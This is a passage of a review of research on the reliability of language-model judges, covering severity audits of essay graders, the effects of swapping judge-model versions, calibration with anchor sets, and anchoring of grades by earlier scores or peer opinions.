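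Panels reduced instability slightly. Combining three strong judges lowered it on the hard version from 25.0% for the best of the three to 24.5%. Combining three weaker judges lowered it from 41.5% to 40.0%. Debates between copies of the same model mostly increased instability. They raised it from 12.9% to 33.4% for a small Qwen model on the easy version, although they lowered it for a larger one on the hard version.

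Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students compare a sample of the answers. The students' instability was 14.5% on the easy version and 33.2% on the hard one. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures include disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself. The results therefore don't show that people are less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

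### An audit of 12 essay judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, combined many judges with repeated grading, using 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1000. The other 1,400 were English essays from the public ASAP collection, each scored by two trained human raters. Twelve judges from four providers graded every Portuguese essay at least three times. One then became unavailable, and the other 11 graded the English essays. Including side experiments, the study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main tests before collecting the data.

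The audit uses a many-facet Rasch model. It treats a mark as the outcome of a contest between the quality of the essay and everything that makes a high mark harder to get:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − repetition effect − step difficulty

Here P_k is the probability that the judge gives mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the mark just below it. The unit is the logit. If an essay is equally likely to get either of two neighbouring marks from one judge, its chance of getting the higher one from a judge one logit more severe is about 27%. The facets are whatever affects the mark, such as the essay, the judge and the criterion. Exam boards need the model because their raters usually grade different essays. In this audit every judge graded every Portuguese essay, so the model could be checked against simple averages, which put the judges in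 the same order of severity. The check mattered because each judge's marks on the five criteria were more alike than the model assumes.

On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli divided the variance of the scores as follows.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay prompt | 3.5% |
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge × prompt | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 7.8% |

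Scores therefore varied far more between judges than between runs of the same judge. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge, scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe, scored them 189 points below it. The 219-point gap between them is more than one full step on each of the five criteria.

Yet the correlations between the judges' scores and the human scores were all between .47 and .56. Since correlation doesn't measure severity, Claude Opus 4.6 could have the highest correlation of the 12 and still be 147 points too severe on average. A team that picked it for that correlation and applied the usual pass mark would fail many students who should pass.

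On the English essays, the average scores of the two trained human raters were never more than 1% of the scale apart, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Because eleven judges will naturally span more than two people, standard deviations give a fairer comparison, and by that measure the judges were still 8 to 15 times as spread out. The judges' severity also depended on the wording of the rubric. Paraphrasing it barely changed their order in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

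A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern comes from human error, because the essays with the lowest human marks include some that a human marked too low by mistake. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human's marks and compared the judges with the other human. On two of the four essay sets, the judges still separated weak and strong essays by less than the human did. The effect was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth.

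Five comparisons are between a newer model and an older one from the same provider. In the table, a positive shift means the newer judge was more lenient. Agreement with the human scores is measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Older and newer judge | Shift in average score | 90% interval for the change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +.025 to +.059 |
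| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −.128 to −.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −.021 to −.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +.122 to +.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −.013 to +.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in different directions, even within the Claude Sonnet line, so a team can't predict the correction for the next version from the last one. All the judges ran on one hosting service, and the comparisons can't separate a change in the model from a change in how the service ran it. Separating them takes studies with frozen weights.

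Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. The first was that a new version would change a judge's severity but not its agreement with humans. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, so a team that tracks kappa would often notice an update, though it would not learn which way or how far the scores had shifted. The second was that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with humans. Some judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was .029 in kappa, and chance alone could produce up to .107. The test was not sensitive enough to rule out smaller reversals.

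A third result concerns halo, the tendency to let a general impression of an essay affect the separate marks for each criterion. At first the judges appeared to show at least as much halo as trained people, but that analysis compared Portuguese essays with English ones. When Sunkavalli had judges and people mark the same English essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result, and regards the question as open.

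### What averaging and calibration can repair

Averaging more runs of one judge steadies its score without making it much more accurate. The typical squared error has three parts:

error² = severity² + disagreement about particular essays + repetition variance / number of runs

Grading each essay more times reduces only the error caused by run-to-run variation. With three runs per essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points against the human scores. If its run-to-run variance was average for the 12 judges, going from one run to an unlimited number would reduce its error from about 246 points to 242. Removing its average severity of 189 points would reduce the error to about 153. Most of the judges were already highly repeatable on a single run, so more runs could reduce their error only slightly.

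Averaging the scores of several judges helps more because some of their differences cancel out, though less so where they share the same errors. But it can't correct a bias in the judges' average, and the 12 judges in the audit averaged 88 points below the human reference.

Adding more test questions does not correct for how severely a judge grades. On MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in the benchmark's average score to the judge's severity. Individual scores vary more between questions than between judges, but averaging over many questions removes most of the variation between questions and leaves a single judge's severity in the result. When one judge compares two AI systems, its severity cancels out, but any bias toward one of them remains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only adding judges can reduce the error from that bias.

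After the planned analysis, Sunkavalli also tested three remedies. The first was calibration against an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers whose quality is known or has been labelled by humans. Subtracting each judge's average gap from the human scores on ten essays cut the typical error on other essays from 191 to 167 points. Using 100 essays cut the error to 160, and fitting a straight line instead of a constant cut it to 154. A more flexible method did worse, at 178, because it fitted quirks of the small anchor set.

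With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration and wrongly passed 1%. Calibration on 100 essays cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. Calibration had mostly corrected a uniform shift in Nova Lite's scores, and the remaining errors came from disagreement with the human scorers about which essays were better. Some of that disagreement may be due to the human scores, since the Portuguese collection has only one per essay and no information about who gave it.

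The second remedy was a monitor that regrades the same 20 essays under the old and new versions. It detected four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays to detect because the change on a single essay varied with a standard deviation of between 47 and 104 points, which makes the average over 20 essays uncertain by roughly 10 to 23 points.

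To reduce halo, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges mark each criterion in a separate call. The median correlation that halo added between the marks fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. Separate calls are worth the extra cost if students or developers will act on the marks for individual criteria, but they do not correct severity.

### What agreement between judges proves

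If several judges agree, they may all be recognising quality or they may share a mistake. One way to tell is to compare three correlations: between judges, between humans, and between judges and humans. If both groups measure the same quality and all their errors are independent, the third should equal the geometric mean of the other two:

r(judge, human) = √(r(judge, judge) × r(human, human))

A lower figure means that the judges agree partly about something the humans don't reward, or the reverse.

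*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured these correlations on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five judges and three people scored each answer. The fourth column of the table shows the formula applied to these results.

| Criterion | Between judges | Between humans | Judge with human, expected | Judge with human, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
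| Linguistic acceptability | .356 | .357 | .356 | .207 |
| Hallucinations | .349 | .364 | .356 | .239 |
| Task quality | .530 | .474 | .501 | .418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less. A team that measured only agreement between the judges would not have noticed this. Task quality, the only criterion with requirements that a grader could check, came closer to the expected figure. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that agreement between judges is more trustworthy for such criteria, which is plausible but rests on one criterion. The gap also varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

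They then averaged the scores of more judges and correlated the result with the average of two human raters. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation rose from about .25 for one judge to .38 for all five. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach about .40, while a third human rater reached about .43. For hallucinations, the estimated limit was just below the third human's figure. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat the third human. They extrapolated both limits from five judges, so the small gaps between the limits and the human figures are uncertain. But the comparison favors the judges, because it compares the average of many judges with a single person.

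Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, warn that if a team stops collecting human grades, its models may come to agree with one another but not with people. They call this meta-evaluation drift. It can occur when one model grades answers, a second grades the first model's grading, and so on. If every model favors fluent answers over accurate ones, each will approve that bias in the grades it checks. Replacing any judge that disagrees with the rest will then raise agreement, even if that judge was right.

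Ulurmak and Kurban present this as a risk, and the survey doesn't describe any observed case of a stack drifting from human judgement over time. The argument depends on judges being able to share a standard that differs from the human one. Mukherjee and colleagues show that this can happen, but they measured it only once. A direct test would collect new human grades at intervals and track all three correlations. It would be a warning sign if the judges increasingly agreed with one another but agreed less with people.

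## Replacing the judge model while the answers stay fixed

When a team replaces its judge model, it usually keeps the prompt, the rubric and the pass mark. An experiment can keep these fixed too and have both models grade the same answers. If their grades then differ by more than chance, the difference must come from the judges. Sunkavalli's essay comparisons came close to this but relied on a hosting service, and changes in the service could also affect the grades. Researchers can rule out such changes by downloading an exact copy of each version of an open-weight model, so that only the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) differ.

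Each version of the judge also has to grade some answers more than once, to separate the effect of the replacement from run-to-run variation. Determining which version is better requires human labels or another outside standard.

### Accuracy after an upgrade

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared two ways of upgrading a judge. One was to use larger models from the same family, Qwen3, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other was to use four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. Three of the study's four datasets contain pairs of answers with a known preference: LLMBar (419 pairs designed to mislead a judge), PandaLM (894 pairs) and a sample from Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs). The fourth has 200 answers to technical questions, which the judge grades on three levels.

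Only the first increase in size clearly helped. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, with a smaller gain on Chatbot Arena. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only these two stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. The smallest judge had done no better than chance on LLMBar, so it had a lot of room to improve. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen model scored slightly lower than the smallest, at 76.9% compared with 77.9%. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

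Stronger judges were less biased, but some bias remained. On LLMBar, reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The newest MiniMax release was at the top of that range. Yang and colleagues also padded answers with harmless filler text. Their measure of the resulting bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

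A new judge model can be about as accurate as the old one and still change many verdicts. If two judges are each right on 80 of 100 pairs, they could agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 40. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) therefore counted the correct judgements that each new version lost. Their judges rated how well a passage answered a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and a rating counted as correct only if it exactly matched the human rating. They kept the prompts fixed and tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. They found no consistent evidence that newer versions judge better.

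Some updates sharply reduced accuracy. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under a prompt that asked for the rating directly, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. Under a prompt that first checked the passage against a list of questions, the same replacement raised accuracy by six points on the first dataset and one point on the second. Yu and colleagues write that under the direct prompt the new model lost 28.0% of the old one's correct judgements. The 28.0% must be a share of all judgements, because losing 28% of the correct ones could lower accuracy by at most 17 points. On that reading, the new model got wrong nearly half of what the old one had got right. Under the question-based prompt, accuracy fell even further when Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, from 47.9% to 15.2% on the first dataset and from 55.3% to 19.3% on the second.

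Smaller updates lost fewer correct judgements. The loss from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was 2.3%. But even a version that improved overall could lose correct judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 under the direct prompt, yet its loss was 5.7%.

Yu and colleagues had a Gemini model classify the losses in the Gemini Flash family, and checked 50 of its classifications by hand. Under the question-based prompt, a third of the losses came from the judge being too strict with marginally relevant passages, and 14% from it being too lenient with passages that only mentioned the topic. In another 18%, the final score contradicted the judge's reasoning.

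### Three replacements on the same research proposals

Zhang and Yang ran a more tightly controlled test with three pairs of open-weight models, comparing Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Google's Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2. The Qwen and Mistral models stayed the same size, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters.

The judges scored machine-learning research proposals from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which were built from papers submitted to a large conference but leave out the papers' results. The human standard is the soundness score that reviewers gave each paper, but the reviewers had seen the results, so a judge can disagree with them without being wrong. The task is also hard for current models. Ho and colleagues found that 12 models approved an average of 74% of the unsound proposals under a standard prompt. A stricter prompt cut this to 20%,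 but the models then recognised only 36% of the sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

Zhang and Yang used 348 proposals. They set aside 48 as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary). Another 220 formed a wider pool, chosen without regard to flaws, and the remaining 80 were for experiments with added information. They preregistered the study in six stages, locking the prompts, analysis code and main measures before each one. They also logged 17 amendments, and some of their later analyses were exploratory.

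The table shows the results when the judges had only the rubric. Shifts and gaps are in standard deviations. For Mistral, the wider pool also includes the 80 proposals from the other experiments.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Gap between clean and flawed anchors | Share of top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
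| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen's shift was almost the same on both sets of proposals, and Zhang and Yang regard it as mainly an origin change. Gemma's average shift was less clear. On the wider pool, the 95% interval ran from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and the anchor result was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. The average was small because larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.20 and 0.43 more lenient on the middle and top thirds, which is an order change.

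The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the pool proposals the same score, so the rise in its average means little. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, sharing less than 5% of their three-word sequences on average. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed slightly more for flawed anchors (8.75) than for clean ones (8.0), whereas the old version had listed more for the clean ones. With only 12 anchors of each kind, this could be chance. Still, the model was clearly reading the proposals, and it failed when converting its assessment into a score.

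Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt restored about a third of the lost spread in the scores. The researchers also tested the same judge on 48 pieces of code, half of which had a bug. It was again more lenient than its predecessor, but it used the scale normally and separated good code from bad nearly as well. The collapse was therefore specific to a particular combination of model, prompt and task.

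The 59% turnover probably exaggerates the effect of the new version. With so many tied scores, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule picks most of the top 30%, and a random choice would change 70% of it. The old Mistral judge's top 30% also changed by 38% when Zhang and Yang ran it twice. They later subtracted the average turnover between two runs of the same version and attributed 12 percentage points to the Qwen replacement, 35 to Gemma and 14 to Mistral. Those figures imply a total turnover of only about 34% for Mistral, presumably because this analysis used a smaller pool and handled ties differently.

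### The belief that newer judges are harsher

Many engineers expect a new judge to be stricter because they reason that a sharper judge detects faults the old one missed. *The Eval Pickle* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a product whose scores fall from 0.91 to 0.83 in a year because of three judge upgrades, each of which made the grading a few points stricter.

A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Qwen became more lenient, and so did the newer judge in two of Sunkavalli's five essay comparisons. Zhang and Yang later added two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider pool. DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than v4-flash on the anchors. The two DeepSeek models are different tiers of the same generation, so this result counts against the idea that more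 capable judges are stricter, but it doesn't test whether newer ones are. The size of the change can also depend on the task, since the new Qwen judge showed no clear shift on code.

The evidence better supports the claim that newer judges are sharper, at least for Qwen and Gemma. Both new versions separated clean anchors from flawed ones much more clearly than the old versions did. A sharper judge can raise the scores of good work as well as lower those of bad work. The new Qwen judge looked lenient because the old one had underrated clean proposals. The old Gemma judge had overrated flawed proposals, which made its successor look strict on the anchors. The average shift in scores therefore depends partly on the old judge's mistakes and partly on the mix of answers.

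Greater leniency doesn't always correct an error, though. The new Qwen judge was also 0.23 standard deviations more lenient on the third of pool proposals that reviewers rated lowest, and Ho and colleagues' results suggest that judges already approve too many weak proposals.

Newer judge models aren't reliably better either. Mistral got worse at telling proposals apart, GPT-5 Mini lost accuracy under one prompt and gained it under another, and the MiniMax releases barely differed. Updates may make judges modestly better or worse on average, but these studies cover too few updates to detect such a trend.

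### What the new version knows

A new version might also grade differently because it knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions the same information, which should make their grades match if a difference in knowledge caused the disagreement.

At the first step, the judges had only the rubric. At the second, they also received neutral facts taken from the proposal, such as the algorithm and datasets it would use. At the third, they received a defect certificate, a short list of flaws based on the reviewers' criticisms. One listed flaw was that the proposal didn't address whether its method might lose its theoretical guarantees. The placebo for the facts was a set of general statements about the field, and the placebo for the certificate was a list of a different proposal's flaws. A model from another family wrote the facts and certificates. The Mistral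 judges received only certificates.

Across 128 proposals, the facts narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. The placebo facts narrowed it at least as much. Qwen's gap fell from 0.32 to 0.24 with the real facts and to 0.15 with the placebo, while Gemma's fell from 0.26 to 0.23 with the real facts and to 0.15 with the placebo. Any effect of the extra text therefore doesn't seem to have come from its content.

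The certificates gave a less definite result. On flawed proposals they narrowed the gap by 0.33 for Qwen and 0.05 for Gemma, and the combined effect could be zero. An exploratory comparison found that real certificates narrowed the gap by 0.21 more than placebo ones, so Zhang and Yang preregistered a repeat with Mistral. The repeat found no effect, but its 95% interval (−0.49 to +0.33) was wide enough to include the effect they were trying to confirm.

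By a rough count of shared words, the facts touched on about 5% of the flaws reviewers had identified, and the certificates touched on 29%. The experiment therefore shows that basic facts about a proposal don't explain the gap. The new version could still better understand what makes a method unsound, and a few added sentences would not give the old version that understanding.

Previous exposure to the papers may also play a small part. The new Qwen model could name the paper behind 29% of the proposals, and the old one 12%. The gap between versions was 0.16 standard deviations larger for proposals the new model recognised. Those papers were also older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause of the larger gap.

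The new Qwen judge was also less affected by criticism that didn't apply. Attaching a placebo certificate, which lists another proposal's flaws, to a clean proposal lowered the old judge's score by 0.95 points but the new one's by only 0.30.

### Converting old scores into new ones

If a new version of the judge only uses the scale differently, a conversion rule should correct the difference. tianpan.co recommends running both judges side by side for a week or two and using the average difference between their scores to convert from one scale to the other.

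Zhang and Yang tried a straight-line conversion based on 24 anchors and required it to remove two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, it overshot and turned a gap of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it turned a gap of 0.06 into one of 0.74. The old Gemma judge had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, and a line fitted to such a narrow range is unreliable outside it.

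Qwen did better with a more representative sample. With 80 proposals drawn at random from the wider pool, the conversion met the two-thirds requirement in 77% of trials for Qwen but only 23% for Gemma. Gemma had little average gap to remove, so failing this test matters less than its scores shifting in opposite directions on weak and strong proposals, which adding a constant can't fix. Fitting a line can stretch the scale, but that helps only if the old scores already separated weak proposals from strong ones. Even when Zhang and Yang fitted the line to the whole pool, the standard deviation of the differences between the Gemma versions' scores fell only from 1.33 points to 1.29.

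For Qwen it fell from 1.14 to 1.06, but most of what remained was probably random variation between runs, which no conversion could remove. Two measurements of the Qwen differences on the same proposals had a reliability of only 0.25, compared with 0.81 for Gemma.

The versions also often gave different reasons for their scores. In an exploratory analysis, another model compared these reasons wherever the score had changed by at least a point. The reasons were the same in substance in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked these classifications against human ones, but they suggest that many of the changes, especially Gemma's, came from a different assessment of the proposal.

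Conversion can still help a team that uses a pass mark. A curve fitted to the anchors reduced disagreement between the two GPT models' verdicts from 32.7% to 19.1% of pool proposals. Conversion doesn't help a team that selects the top 30%, because it leaves the old ranking unchanged.

### An audit before the new judge takes over

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that a team can run before the new judge grades anything important. The old and new judges both score a set of anchors from the team's kind of work, some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The team then goes through three questions in order.

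| Question | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped telling answers apart? | More than half the scores are the same, or the gap between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Have answers changed rank? | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeated rankings by either version | Rescore the old answers, or keep the old judge |
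| Have the scores only shifted? | More than 10% of verdicts at the pass mark change | Calibrate on the anchors |

The first question has two criteria because the gap alone is unreliable. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, Mistral's gap fell below the 0.30 threshold only about half the time, but the clustering of its scores on one value was clear. For judges that still work, they estimate that about 24 anchors are enough if the set includes both clean and flawed ones.

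The thresholds are conventional values that Zhang and Yang formalised after seeing some of the data, so the three original replacements can't validate them. The GPT and DeepSeek pairs were a fairer test because the thresholds were already fixed. The audit recommended calibration for both. A larger rescoring confirmed the shift for GPT, but DeepSeek had no such check.

However, these tests applied only the criteria for withholding and calibrating. The two GPT versions' rankings of the anchors had a correlation of 0.85, while repeated rankings by the same version reached 0.89 and 0.92. Taken literally, the second question would have led to rescoring, as it would for all three open-weight pairs, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a case for calibration. The second question needs a margin for chance and a decision about how much reordering a team can accept. Without them, few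 replacements would reach the third question.

Anchors can also misrepresent the size of a shift. They overstated the shift for Gemma and understated the change in GPT's verdicts, which was 12.5% on the anchors and 32.7% on the wider pool. Zhang and Yang advise grading a larger sample when a result is close to a threshold. A team also needs a separate audit for each kind of work, since Mistral failed on proposals but worked on code. Zhang and Yang's evidence comes almost entirely from proposals.

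Nobody has yet tried the audit in the field on a switch to another model family, which tends to be more disruptive than an update within a family. For the 12 cross-family pairs in Zhang and Yang's data, the switch changed between 40% and 77% of the top 30%, compared with 34% to 52% for updates within a family.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar strictness either. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models from several families check 600 answers against reference solutions. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their errors that came from accepting wrong answers varied by up to 56 percentage points between models. Each judge made only about 21 errors on average, so the exact size of that difference is uncertain.

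## Showing a judge earlier scores or other agents' opinions

A judge running on the same model can also grade the same answer differently if the rest of its prompt changes. A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so earlier grades can affect it only if the surrounding software puts them in its prompt, as many systems do. When a draft comes back for another round, the prompt may include the number of attempts, the last score or other agents' comments. Judges on a panel may also read and answer one another's verdicts.

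A judge that sees an earlier score or another agent's opinion no longer grades independently. Suppose one judge gives a draft 2 out of 5, and a second judge that saw only the draft would give it 4, for an average of 3. If the second judge sees the 2 and settles on 3, the average drops to 2.5 because the first score has influenced both grades. The judges also appear to agree more closely than they would have if they had graded separately, so a reliability statistic would rise even though the second grade adds less information.

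### Scores given in the same reply

Earlier scores can affect later ones even within a single reply. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. A language model generates each part of its reply based on the text before it, so the coherence score was already in the input when GPT-4 chose the consistency score. The two scores had a correlation of 0.979. In human ratings the correlation was only 0.315, since a well-organised summary can still misreport the article.

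The high correlation could also come from a halo effect, which doesn't depend on the order of the scores. But Stureborg and colleagues also moved coherence to different places in the list. GPT-3.5's rank correlation with expert ratings of coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. The earlier scores seem to have slightly lowered its agreement with the experts.

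Giving each criterion its own call keeps the other scores out of the input, and in Sunkavalli's essay audit it roughly halved halo, but it may not make the verdicts more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three much newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of human-graded work. Each judge graded everything twice, once with a call per criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. Accuracy clearly differed in only four of the 27 comparisons, and each method was more accurate in two of them. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

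With these models, a team that only wants accurate verdicts can probably grade a whole rubric at once. But accuracy is a poor test for halo, because the same number of errors can be scattered over many answers or concentrated in a few where one bad impression distorted every mark. The second pattern is worse for anyone who relies on the separate marks.

### A low score from an earlier attempt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studies anchoring by scores left over from a previous round. Anchoring is the tendency of a number seen beforehand to pull a later estimate towards it. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 said 25%, and those who saw 65 said 45%.

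The researchers wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Each task had one fixed answer, which GPT-5.2 wrote to be competent but not exceptional. Judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions. In the first, the judge received only the task, the answer and the rubric. In the second, the prompt added that the answer was a revision. In the third, the prompt also gave an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The prior score was always below the pass mark because accepted work would not normally come back for another round.

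Eight models graded each text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures. About 185,000 of the 192,000 calls returned a usable score. The answers never changed and the prior scores were unrelated to their quality, so an independent judge should have given the same average score in all three conditions. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
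|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, and only Llama 3.1 8B's change could be zero. The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error. A small shift can still matter when scores lie near the pass mark. Gemma's scores did, and it accepted noticeably fewer answers after an average drop of only 0.07 points. Claude's change varied widely between tasks, as its 95% interval of −1.14 to −0.25 shows.

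The effect was weakest in code review, where scores fell by an average of 0.05 points across the eight models, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 in the other three categories. Perhaps a judge has less room for interpretation because code either works or doesn't. But there were only five code-review texts, and the models differed a good deal on them, so this isn't a strong reason to leave old scores in a code reviewer's prompt.

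Anchoring may not fully describe how a prior score affects a judge's grade. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision and 4.36 when it included a prior score. The probability that its score began with a 5 fell from 93% to practically zero, and it made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. An anchor of 1.0 should have pulled the grade down further, so the judge seems to have reacted more to the existence of a failed attempt than to the number. On a summarisation text, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points, which looks like anchoring.

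The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because the third condition added an attempt number as well as a score. It also had no condition with a high prior score, so it couldn't show whether high scores raise later ones, which could lead judges to accept weak work.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether telling the judge to ignore the history would help, using GPT-4.1 on the summarisation text. They also tested telling it to analyse each criterion separately before scoring.

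| Added instruction | Average score without history | Average score with a low prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard prior scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the drop, and the reasoning prompt made it larger. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the judge still gave lower scores when it saw a prior score. The warning also raised scores both with and without history. A team that looked only at the scores given with history, which rose from 3.82 to 4.04, might conclude that the warning had partly worked.

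The second test used real data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had sorted 441 samples into compliant, drifting and prohibited. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 rechecked those 222 without seeing the classifier's labels, it corrected 48. When it saw the labels, it corrected only 25, which is 48% fewer.

For the 219 samples that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers invented a wrong label and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these samples correctly when shown no earlier verdict. It changed 17 of the 167 (10.18%) to the invented label. A few might have changed on a second run anyway, but across all 219 samples, the number of verdicts matching the invented label rose from 25 to 41, more than chance would explain.

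The warning worked better here. With it, accuracy on the 219 samples was 74.4% both with and without the false label, and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts changed to that label. But on the samples the classifier had got wrong, the old label still cut GPT-4.1's correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%. The reasoning prompt didn't clearly help on either group. A team that relies on a warning therefore has to test it on its own task, and it is simpler to leave out history the judge doesn't need.

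All eight judges were released in 2024 or 2025. Newer judges may be less influenced by a stray earlier score, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

### What other agents said

Peer context, meaning what other agents have said or decided about a task, can affect a grade in two ways. An agent may change its answer after reading its peers' opinions, and the judge may grade that answer differently because it has read them too. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated the two effects by having judges grade the same answer with and without the peer context.

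An agent first answered a question in one to three sentences. It then read statements from six people with invented names and answered again. The six were all right, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. Judges rated the new answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once seeing only the question and answer (blind) and once also seeing the six statements (informed). The 1,500 questions came from three benchmarks. Four small open-weight models from 2024 served as both agents and judges. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4-mini also served as judges, but rated only answers to TruthfulQA questions.

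The peers changed the answers, and wrong peers had more influence than correct ones. On TruthfulQA, a separate classifier estimated the average probability that an answer supported the chosen wrong claim at 14% without peers, 9% after correct peers and 33% after wrong peers. Lower grades after wrong peers are therefore partly deserved, and researchers who used only informed judges could not tell how much of the drop came from the judges.

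Guerra and colleagues estimate the judge's part with a model of how judge j rates answer i:

μ = α_j(θ_i − β_j) + γ_j d_i

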